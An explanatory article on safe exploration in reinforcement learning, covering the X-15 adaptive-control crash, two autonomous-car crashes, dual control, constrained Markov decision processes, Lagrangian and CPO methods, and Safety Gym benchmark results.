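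Barshi and colleagues put the arcing first among the causes. They also fault ground control, which kept telling Adams that the flight looked good despite clear signs of malfunction. In their view, the loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as procedure required. Edwards Air Force Base's photo caption *X-15 in flight* mentions only a "non-robust adaptive controller", leaving out the wiring, the instruments and the people on the ground. A fixed, moderate gain would probably have avoided the final oscillation, but whether it would have prevented the spin is much less clear.

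Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. One of the system's 65 flights was fatal, but the X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that was dangerous for many other reasons.

The MH-96 raised and lowered its gains by a rule that engineers had written in advance. It was not a reinforcement learning system, because it received no reward, did not estimate how much reward different actions would bring, and did not try actions to improve such estimates. Lupu and colleagues note that adaptive control and reinforcement learning both change a machine's behaviour while it operates, but that adaptive control does so to compensate for changed conditions, while reinforcement learning can also acquire complex new behaviour.

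The accident still matters for safe exploration because the controller found its limit by approaching instability until it measured a warning sign, and it failed when something hid that sign. A robot that uses a force sensor to learn where danger begins can fail the same way if the sensor saturates or responds late.

### Were two road crashes caused by exploration?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that two fatal car crashes are examples of safe exploration problems. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Both companies used data from cars on public roads to improve their software. Raji and Dobbe call this public beta-testing of products that were expected to fail, which put other road users at risk so that the companies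 could learn.

Their definition of safe exploration covers any harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process, including harm from collecting training examples. This is broader than the usual meaning in reinforcement learning, where exploration means choosing an action whose outcome is uncertain.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes, and its findings are mostly about supervision. In Tempe, the Uber operator was looking at a phone throughout the trip. Managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, and the NTSB criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida, the Tesla's software did not recognise the coming collision, so it neither warned the driver nor braked. The NTSB found that the driver relied too heavily on Autopilot, and that checking for hands on the steering wheel was a poor way to keep a driver engaged.

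By the test above, neither crash was exploration harm. Nothing in Raji and Dobbe's account suggests that either car tried an unusual manoeuvre to find out what would happen. The cars recorded data as they drove, but the software would presumably have driven the same way without recording. A better exploration rule would not have saved either victim, though an attentive driver might have. Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Those failures fit the fourth question better, but confirming that would require knowing what the training data contained.

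Raji and Dobbe could reply that the companies were exploring, even if the cars were not, because a company that puts an unfinished system on a public road takes an uncertain action to gain information. People who never agreed to the experiment bear some of the risk. That ethical objection is fair, but if every trial of an unfinished product counts as exploration, the word no longer helps an engineer decide what to fix.

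Their stronger point is that a technical cause only partly explains the harm. Uber had a way to monitor its operators and Tesla's driver could override the car, but neither safeguard worked when it was needed. Similarly, ground control could have called off the X-15 flight, and Adams could have disengaged the MH-96. The test therefore needs a fifth question, whatever the answers to the first four: what should have stopped the harm, and why did it fail?

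### Injuries to people

None of these studies describes a robot injuring someone through an exploratory action. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because workplace injuries are more likely to appear in the records of employers and regulators than in papers about learning methods. Even in those records, a report of an arm striking a technician would not establish the cause unless it included whether the policy was still learning.

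If such injuries are rare, better methods may be part of the reason. In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) first trained a two-armed mobile robot in a rough simulator to build a set of movements that avoids dangerous behaviour. The real robot then learned each task in less than an hour by choosing among those movements. Limits like these probably prevent some damage, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the HoneyBadger fell about once a minute and nobody appears to have been hurt.

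The robots' size and their distance from people probably matter more. The Open Ant, ToddlerBot and the HoneyBadger are all light, and most of the learning took place in laboratories or other controlled spaces. A 12 kg robot loses a few seconds when it falls, but a full-sized humanoid could injure someone standing next to it. People still have to come close to the machines to reset them, though.

Poor reporting makes it hard to say more about the harm. *Gait in Eight* counts falls but not breakages, and *ASAP* mentions two damaged humanoids among its limitations. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that detailed data on failures and near misses during physical contact are scarce. They are concerned with data for training robots, but the scarcity also makes risk harder to estimate.

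These studies are much too short to show that learning is safe around people, even if nobody was hurt in them. Suppose nobody was hurt during the 660 robot-hours of the AgiBot packing study. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of no injuries is $e^{-660\lambda}$. That chance drops below 5 percent only when $\lambda$ exceeds about $3/660$, or one injury every 220 hours. The record would therefore be compatible with a robot that works 2,000 hours a year and injures someone nine times a year.

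## How did safe exploration become a research area of its own?

Control engineers were designing machines that learned during operation before anyone trained a robot by reinforcement learning. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces adaptive control to autopilot design and places the X-15's controller in the field's early years. *Adaptive Control* (2018), a set of lecture slides, describes the method of the time as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it" and dates the emergence of a theory to the 1970s.

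### Steering and learning at once

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum began a series of papers on what he called dual control. When a machine's behavior is not fully known, the controller's commands must both steer the machine and reveal how it responds. The best command for one purpose may be a poor one for the other.

A small example shows the conflict. A cart is a distance $x$ from its target, and a command $u$ moves it to $x+bu$. The controller does not know $b$, the strength of the motor, but has an estimate with mean $\hat b$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If it treats the estimate as exact, it sends $u=-x/\hat b$. A cautious controller minimises the expected squared error instead,

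$$\mathbb E[(x+bu)^2]=(x+\hat b u)^2+\sigma^2u^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u=-\frac{\hat b\,x}{\hat b^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\hat b=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the cautious controller makes half the correction. With $\sigma=3$ it makes a tenth.

Small commands also teach the controller little. If both the uncertainty about $b$ and the sensor noise are Gaussian, and the noise has variance $s^2$, the variance after one observation, $\sigma_{\text{new}}^2$, satisfies

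$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\frac{u^2}{s^2}.$$

A controller that is very uncertain about $b$ therefore hardly moves, so it learns almost nothing and stays uncertain. A dual controller issues larger commands than a purely cautious one would, because knowing $b$ better will improve its later commands. Feldbaum called the restraint caution and the extra action probing.

*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) distinguishes adaptive controllers, which learn only from observations they have already made, from dual controllers, which also take account of what they will observe later. Computing the best balance is intractable, as Wittenmark explains in *Adaptive dual control* (2002), so engineers often start with a cautious controller and add probing, for instance through an extra term in its loss function. Feldbaum anticipated this in 1963,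 when he called approximate methods the most important problem for the immediate future (quoted in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

Reinforcement learning researchers call this conflict the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. But caution in the cart example only protects performance. The formula penalizes a large error more than a small one, but the controller can correct either on the next step, and the formula doesn't include failures it can't correct, such as the cart rolling off the table.

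### Mistakes that a learner cannot undo

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) focused on that kind of mistake. Algorithms such as R-max had been proven to explore efficiently, but the proofs assumed that the learner could get from any state to any other. In such an environment, which mathematicians call ergodic, the learner can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that most physical systems would break before the learner had explored much, as when a helicopter crashes and cannot fly back to where it started.

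Moldovan and Abbeel wanted an algorithm to explore as cautiously as people do when they learn. A novice flying a model helicopter lifts it slightly, puts it down and repeats this a few times, staying low enough that cutting the power would still bring it down safely. They therefore allowed only exploration that kept the probability of getting back to the start at or above a chosen level. They tested this in simulations, including one of Martian terrain.

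Moldovan and Abbeel wrote that safe exploration was already the focus of many articles, but they disagreed with some of them about uncertainty. Hans and colleagues (2008), for example, called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a threshold, and an action unsafe if it led to such a transition. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that this method relied on the best available estimate of what an action would do and ignored how uncertain that estimate was.

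The objection matters on real terrain. Suppose a rover may drive into a hollow, and its designers think the slope is equally likely to let it out every time or never. Averaging the two possibilities gives a model in which each attempt to climb out has a 50 percent chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying seems certain to escape. In fact, it has a 50 percent chance of being stuck permanently.

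In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars needed to check both that it was avoiding dangerous ground and that it had a way back. When it only avoided dangerous ground, it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. When it only checked for a way back, it classified every location as reachable, so the check ruled nothing out.

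### Changing the goal or changing the trials

By 2015 there were enough safe reinforcement learning methods to warrant a survey. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divided them into those that change what the learner tries to maximise and those that keep the usual objective but change how the learner explores.

One way to change the objective is to judge each policy by its worst outcome instead of its average:

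$$\max_\pi \min_{w} R(w),$$

where $R(w)$ is the total reward of $w$, one of the sequences of events that can occur under policy $\pi$. García and Fernández borrow an example from Heger (1994). Leaving aside a small amount common to both, one policy earns 311 on average but only 44 in the worst case, while another always earns 310. The ordinary objective favours the first policy for the sake of a single point, and the worst-case objective favours the second. The worst-case rule can be far too timid, however. Gaskett (2003) tested a learning algorithm based on it in a simulated world with cliffs and found its pessimism so extreme that it could do more harm than good.

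A less drastic objective subtracts a penalty for the probability of ending in an error state, such as a crash. But the learner has to estimate that probability, and García and Fernández point out that the usual method requires it to visit error states repeatedly. The learner may therefore crash many times during training before it has a policy that avoids crashes.

Their own earlier algorithm, PI-SRL, is an example of changing the exploration. It starts from a policy that is robust but not very good, and keeps a library of situations that it has already handled safely. If $d(s)$ is the distance from the current state $s$ to the nearest situation in the library, the risk is

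$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d(s)\le\theta,\\ 1 & \text{if } d(s)>\theta.\end{cases}$$

When the risk is 1, a teacher chooses the action. The teacher can be a person or a simple controller and need not be an expert. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández tested the algorithm on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and running a business. They later concluded that with a sharp threshold the teacher could step in too late, so they replaced it with a probability of the teacher stepping in that rises as the learner approaches unfamiliar states.

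García and Fernández acknowledge in their survey that the two categories overlap, because a learner with a different objective will also explore differently. They list Moldovan and Abbeel's work, which has exploration in its title, under changes to the objective because it adds a constraint to the quantity being maximised, but they accept that methods of this kind could have gone in the other group.

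A more useful result of the survey is its argument that a learner in a dangerous setting needs outside knowledge to avoid every disaster, because otherwise it can discover a danger only by encountering it. Demonstrations supply some of this knowledge, but further exploration can take the learner to states that nobody demonstrated. The designer of a method in any category therefore has to ask where the learner's knowledge of danger comes from.

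### Safe exploration joins a list of AI safety problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues (2016), listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems. The paper grouped it with failures under unfamiliar conditions, because in both cases a system can do harm through lack of knowledge even when its designer has specified the right objective.

Amodei and colleagues began with the solution engineers already used, which was to hard-code safe behavior. A learning helicopter, for example, can have a rule that overrides its policy near the ground and spins the propellers to gain height. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A system running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in too many ways for anyone to write a rule for each. Amodei and colleagues argued that a general method would save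 engineering work even for the helicopter.

They thought that such a method should be possible because a little knowledge often goes a long way. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can tell that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. They described six routes that research had taken:

| Route | What it involves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive objectives | Penalise variable or very bad results as well as low average reward | Nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks |
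| Demonstrations | Learn from an expert, then stray only a limited distance from the expert's behaviour | The learner may still need to explore |
| Simulated exploration | Learn about dangers in a simulator and act more cautiously outside it | A simulator cannot capture every complex situation |
| Bounded exploration | Explore freely where even the worst action does limited harm | Designers must know where that is |
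| Trusted policy oversight | Allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover | It requires a model of the environment |
| Human oversight | Ask a person about risky actions | There may be too many actions, or too little time to judge them |

Later systems used several of these approaches. The LEGO-sorting robot used the second, making small corrections to a policy learned from demonstrations. Google's cooling controller used bounded exploration, varying fans and valves within a range chosen to be safe.

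Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems, but much of that research had not been applied to the kind of system that worried them. They suggested adapting several of the existing methods to newer reinforcement learning systems.

They also asked for better tests. Helicopter competitions and simulated Mars rover tasks already penalized careless exploration, but a learner might learn to avoid the particular traps in one test without learning to avoid danger in general. They proposed a broad set of environments with different kinds of trap, physical and abstract, in which a clever learner could predict the catastrophe before causing it. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019), a set of simulated tasks with hazards, partly met this need. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues still found no common benchmark for comparing different approaches to safety on the same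 contact-heavy robot task, so they scored rival methods using the results each study reported under its own conditions.

### Control and learning meet again

The literature grew quickly after García and Fernández's survey. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) estimate that safe reinforcement learning went from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years. Meanwhile, control researchers were adding machine learning to their own methods. Brunke and colleagues wanted to give reinforcement learning and control researchers a common vocabulary.

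Traditional control starts from a model of the machine and offers guarantees under known conditions. Adaptive control, for instance, usually requires engineers to know the form of the equations and leaves only some numbers in them to learn. Reinforcement learning can start from data alone and cope with more kinds of machine, but it usually gives up the guarantees. Brunke and colleagues write both as one problem, with a model of the machine, a cost that defines the task, and a set of safety constraints. Each part can be known, unknown or a mixture. The model, for example, becomes

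$$f=\bar f+\hat f,$$

where $\bar f$ is what the engineers know beforehand and $\hat f$ is what the machine has to learn.

They also distinguish three levels of safety. Suppose a gripper should never press with more than 20 newtons, and let $c_k$ be its force at step $k$, in newtons, minus 20, so a positive value is a violation.

- At level III, $c_k\le 0$ at every step.
- At level II, $\Pr(c_k\le 0)\ge p$ at every step, for a chosen probability $p$.
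- At level I, the method only encourages safety, for example by penalising violations or by limiting their expected total cost.

Level II can be weaker than it sounds. With $p=0.999$ and 20 commands a second, the gripper could press too hard once every 50 seconds on average and still meet the requirement.

Brunke and colleagues find that methods typically reach level II or III if they start from a model of the machine or add a separate check to a learned policy. Most reinforcement learning methods without such a model stay at level I. The higher levels depend on assumptions, such as a known limit on how far the real machine can depart from the model. If a payload is heavy enough to exceed that limit, the guarantee no longer applies. A level III method with a wrong model could therefore do more damage than a level I method trained on the real machine, though with a good model the level III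 method has a large advantage.

Gu, Yang and colleagues likewise write in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe control has a long history, while safe reinforcement learning is still at an early stage.

### What the terms mean

Safe reinforcement learning is a broader term than safe exploration. García and Fernández define it as learning policies that maximise expected reward where it is important to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "and/or", a method that explores unsafely, breaking forty grippers in training, can still count as safe reinforcement learning if the policy it produces never breaks another.

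The broader term also covers risks other than physical damage. García and Fernández include a system that helped New York State collect taxes within legal and business limits. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) review safety together with robustness, the ability to cope when conditions change.

Safe exploration usually refers to harm during learning, but researchers disagree about how much harm it permits. Moldovan and Abbeel accept a small chance that the machine will be unable to return to earlier states, because in most environments some unlucky sequence of events could break it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, aim for a learner that never violates its constraints. Their method first learns a model of how actions affect safety from recordings of arbitrary actions, so this goal doesn't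 cover any violations that occurred during recording.

The stricter aim remains attractive because the risk of unsafe trials limits where systems can learn. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best reinforcement learning systems are confined to simulators because they need extensive and possibly unsafe trials. This is no longer true of every system, since some robots now practise on hardware.

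Zhang and colleagues use "safe exploration" in two ways in their survey of tasks that depend on sustained, changing contact, such as inserting a peg, grinding a surface or massaging a person. Their abstract defines safe exploration as reducing the risk of unsafe actions during learning, and safe execution as keeping a policy robust and within its constraints once it is in use. But when they sort the methods, they use safe exploration to mean learning before contact and safe execution to mean learning during contact.

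A robot that presses a peg against a hole while still learning to insert it is exploring by the first definition and executing by the second. The survey lists methods for learning the right arm stiffness under both headings, so an engineer comparing them has to read both sections.

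## What does it mean to be safe while learning, and can a limit on cost achieve it?

Researchers usually limit the harm a learner may do by giving it a budget. The learner incurs a cost for each unsafe event, counted separately from its reward, and the designer sets the most cost it may incur on average. Any budget above zero permits some harm, and a learner trained with the common methods for meeting a budget usually has to cause harm before it can learn to avoid it.

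### The budget and the crashes it allows

The standard formal problem is the constrained Markov decision process. If a policy $\pi$ earns reward $r_t$ and pays cost $c_t$ at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, the learner has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d.$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost of an episode and $d$ is the safety budget. A robot can have several costs with separate budgets, such as one for collisions and one for motor temperature.

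*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed a limit on cost as the standard formulation for safe exploration. It argued that a designer who instead subtracts a penalty from the reward can't tell in advance what behaviour a given penalty will produce. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already shown this problem in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. With a penalty of 1, the robot ran up very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. When designers set a limit on cost, they specify the result they want and the learning method finds the penalty.

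The designer still has to decide what counts as a cost, and any danger the designer forgets adds nothing to the measured cost. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. Learning and reusing costs would make them easier to specify, but wouldn't guarantee that the list of costs is complete.

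Suppose that a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and that the budget is 0.1 per episode. A policy that crashes once in ten episodes meets the limit. If the learner uses policies like this throughout 1,000 training episodes, the expected number of crashes is

$$1{,}000\times 0.1=100,$$

and the learner has stayed within its budget the whole time.

The designer would have to set the budget at 0.001 to expect no more than one crash in the whole run. If crashes are independent, it takes about 3,000 episodes without a crash to confirm with 95 percent confidence that a policy's crash rate is below 0.001. That is three times the length of the training run, and the policy would have to stay the same during those episodes.

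Whether 100 crashes are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. The HoneyBadger robot fell 203 times in 189 minutes and kept learning. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept a positive budget for things like wear or battery use, which matter only if they add up. They set the budget to zero for robots working near people, where they consider any collision unacceptable.

Many studies also discount costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ as they do with rewards. This simplifies the mathematics but can hide late accidents. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts as only 0.0066 of a crash, so a policy that crashed then in every episode would still be well within a budget of 0.1.

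### One policy or every policy

The formula limits the cost of one policy, but training produces a series of them, $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$. A developer who cares only about the finished machine needs $J_c(\pi_N)\le d$. For safety during learning, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require

$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every episode } n.$$

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) sets the same requirement for SOOPER, a method that switches to a fallback policy when the agent risks exceeding the budget.

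In the crash example, suppose the crash rate falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over the 1,000 episodes. The final policy meets the limit, but the robot has crashed about 500 times. If every policy had met the limit, the expected number of crashes would have been at most 100.

The stricter requirement applies from the first episode, before the learner has any experience of its own. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume that the designer can supply enough prior knowledge to identify at least one safe policy.

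### Stricter definitions of safety

An average also doesn't show how harm is spread across episodes. Two policies can both average ten collisions per 100 episodes, even if policy A has one collision in each of ten episodes and policy B has all ten in a single episode.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any collision in an episode | 10% | 1% |
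| Average collisions in the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 10 |

The ordinary budget treats the policies as equally safe. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level $C$:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t} c_t\ge C\Big)\le p.$$

With $C=1$ and $p=0.05$, policy B satisfies this constraint and policy A does not. The constraint does not depend on how far an episode's cost exceeds $C$.

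Conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, has the opposite emphasis. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a limit of 2, policy A meets the limit and policy B exceeds it. This measure suits a designer who fears rare disasters, but estimating it takes a lot of data because only one episode in 100 counts toward the average.

A designer can also limit the cost in every state separately:

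$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[c(s,a)\big]\le d\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Ray and colleagues attribute this form to Dalal and colleagues. It stops a policy from offsetting recklessness near a person by being cautious elsewhere. But it applies only one step ahead. A vehicle heading for a wall at full speed incurs no cost until impact, when no action can prevent the crash. The limit works only if the cost also covers states from which a crash is unavoidable.

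Moldovan and Abbeel's rule requires that the learner can probably return to where it started, and it doesn't use a cost. Ray and colleagues object that it forbids useful irreversible actions along with harmful ones. For instance, a robot could not glue two parts together. The rule can also permit serious harm, since an arm that has struck someone can usually still move back to its starting position.

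As Wagner and colleagues point out, a constrained Markov decision process can express even the strictest requirement, that the learner never violates a limit. Costs are never negative, so if the expected cost is zero, the probability of any violation is also zero. The difficulty is finding a method that meets the requirement.

### Putting a price on cost

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names two dominant approaches for learners that don't build a model of their environment. One is the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and cost in a single quantity,

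$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected reward and $\lambda\ge 0$ is a price on cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average cost per episode, $J_c(\pi_k)$.
3. Change the price to $\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ sets how fast it moves.
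4. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda_{k+1}$ times cost.

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can handle the last step. Two common choices are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which both restrict how much the policy changes at each update. Researchers call the combinations PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each delivery and has a budget of 0.1 crashes per episode. The penalty per crash starts at 0 and changes after each batch of 100 episodes, with $\alpha=10$. The crash counts are invented. In the first batch the robot crashes 50 times, an average of 0.5 per episode, so the penalty rises to $10\times(0.5-0.1)=4$. A crash now cancels out the reward from four deliveries. In the second batch the robot crashes 30 times, and the penalty rises to 6. In the third it crashes 10 times, which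 meets the budget, so the penalty stays at 6. If it crashes only 4 times in the next batch, the penalty falls to 5.4 and the policy can take slightly more risk.

By the end of the third batch, the robot has crashed 90 times, three times the limit. The penalty for crashing rose only because of those crashes. Achiam and colleagues note that this method guarantees a safe policy only once training has converged.

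A designer can instead start with a high penalty on cost. When Achiam and colleagues started the penalty at 1,000, their simplest simulated robots stayed within the limit, but the reward could be much lower. They also argued that this protection wouldn't last, because once the penalty has fallen, the robot may discover a new and more dangerous skill faster than the penalty can rise again. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its costs rose sharply.

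When the cost budget is zero, the penalty weight can rise but never fall, because the average cost can never be below zero. Wagner and colleagues find that the result depends heavily on the weight's starting value. If it is too low, the policy may stay unsafe, and if it is too high, the policy may stay too conservative to do the task.

### Choosing only updates that should be safe

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) so that every policy during training would at least nearly satisfy the cost limit. At each update, CPO searches near the current policy for the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps predicted cost within the limit. It doesn't carry a penalty weight on cost over from one update to the next.

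The prediction uses the advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, which is how much more reward follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ than from acting as the current policy $\pi_k$ usually would. A second function, $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, does the same for cost. The new policy is the solution to

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

subject to

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d
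\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The states in these averages come from running the current policy, and the actions come from the candidate policy. All costs here are discounted. The last condition limits how much the candidate's action probabilities may differ from the current policy's, because the predictions are reliable only for policies similar to the one that gathered the data. Researchers call the set of permitted policies the trust region.

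A neural network has too many parameters to solve this exactly, so CPO approximates the solution. From a batch of episodes, it estimates the direction that raises reward fastest, the direction that raises cost fastest, and the gap between the current cost and the budget. It treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the parameters and calculates the best step. It then shortens the step, if necessary, until the estimates satisfy the conditions. If no step inside the trust region would bring the cost within budget, CPO ignores reward for that update and moves in the direction that lowers cost fastest.

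The mathematical guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If the update solves the problem above exactly, then

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose a single action. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the added term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If $\epsilon_c$ is only 0.01 crashes, the guarantee allows 14 crashes more than the budget. This is a worst case, and real overshoots are usually far smaller, but a bound this loose is little use to someone standing beside the robot.

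In simulation, CPO kept costs near the limit. On the two simplest tasks, a point-like robot followed the limit almost exactly, while the Lagrangian version often overshot or overcorrected. Achiam and colleagues improved the results by adding to the cost a predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state, which gave the learner a safety margin.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" describes its algorithm, CPO, as guaranteed to nearly satisfy constraints at each update, whereas Vignola and colleagues list it among algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence. They differ largely because the descriptions fit different versions of CPO. The exact update has a loose guarantee, but the version people run relies on sampled data and approximations, so it can break the limit during training.

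### Why the learner usually has to crash first

Before the first crash, every recorded cost is zero, so the estimated average cost and the estimated effect of any action on cost are also zero. In the Lagrangian method, the Lagrange multiplier therefore does not rise, and in CPO, every step inside the trust region appears to satisfy the budget. Both methods then pursue reward without accounting for the danger.

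Rare dangers are especially hard to learn about. Suppose a policy crashes once in 1,000 episodes and the learner updates it after every 30. About 97 percent of those batches contain no crash, so the learner would usually update the policy as if it were perfectly safe, even if its true crash rate were far above the allowed limit.

One crash isn't enough either, because the standard versions of these methods learn from a batch of experience and then discard it. Ray and colleagues conclude that such learners "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". They suggest reducing the number of unsafe events by storing old experience or learning a model of the environment.

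*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the same problem in simulated driving, where the cost typically appears only at the moment of collision. The learner has to collide before it can work out that the states just before the collision were dangerous. The weight on the cost changes later still, after the episode has ended.

They tried to provide an earlier warning by using CLIP, a pretrained model, to score how well images matched written descriptions, including one of a racing car about to hit a barrier. They found no evidence that the scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision. On the hardest setting of the driving simulator MetaDrive, the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget fell from 31.6 to 19.4 percent. But if the scores didn't rise before collisions, earlier warnings can't explain that improvement, and on the easiest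 setting the share increased from 14.0 to 32.7 percent.

A designer can prevent some crashes by penalizing warning signs, such as excessive speed, high contact force or a small distance to an obstacle. The learner is then penalized before it causes harm, provided that the designer foresaw the danger and can measure it.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for comparing methods of this kind. In the announcement, OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

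The environments had three robots. Point moved on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving. Car had two separately driven wheels, and Doggo had four legs. Each robot could be given the task of reaching a goal, pressing the right button or pushing a box to a target. The dangers included marked areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layouts of the 18 environments with dangers changed at the start of every episode so that a robot could not memorise a safe route.

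Ray and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to each step with any unsafe interaction and 0 to every other step, and set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They recorded the final policy's reward and cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the total number of steps. The cost rate counts every unsafe step in training, but a long safe period can make an early run of accidents look small.

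The results below are averages over all 18 environments, as rounded percentages of the figures for PPO, which ignored safety.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the budget | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but gave up most of the reward. CPO earned much more reward but broke the limit in almost every environment, which contradicted the earlier comparison by Achiam and colleagues. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors and inferred that their tasks were harder than those in earlier tests. They had also left out the learned prediction of unsafe states that had given CPO a safety margin in the earlier comparison. They tuned the methods by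 hand and ran each only three times per environment, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

With Doggo, the safe learners barely learned to move. PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's reward, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5 percent of it. Even a successful run could involve a lot of unsafe behaviour. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a learner that stayed exactly at the limit would have spent 250,000 of those steps in unsafe interactions.

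### Results since then

Other researchers have since maintained and expanded Safety Gym under the name Safety-Gymnasium. Wagner and colleagues used its hardest navigation tasks and some speed-limit tasks to test methods with a budget of zero. They trained each method for 20 million steps and repeated the training five times. The table gives the share of episodes at the end of training that had no violations, followed by the average reward.

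| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 47%, 2.8 | 79%, 0.11 | 86%, −1.5 | 68%, 2.4 |
| Car robot, reach goals | 45%, 2.6 | 75%, 0.29 | 82%, −0.89 | 66%, 2.1 |
| Car robot, drive in a circle | 86%, 8.7 | 81%, 13 | 99%, 0.96 | 99%, 7.5 |
| One-legged hopper, obey speed limit | 58%, 890 | 60%, 160 | 100%, 880 | 100%, 860 |

CPO seems to take too many risks in Safety Gym but to be too cautious here, and the budget probably explains much of the difference. When the budget is zero, CPO can rarely find a nearby policy that satisfies it, so it spends much of its training lowering cost and ignoring reward. Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction at each update and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. It was better at combining safety with useful work,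 but about a third of its goal-reaching episodes still included a violation.

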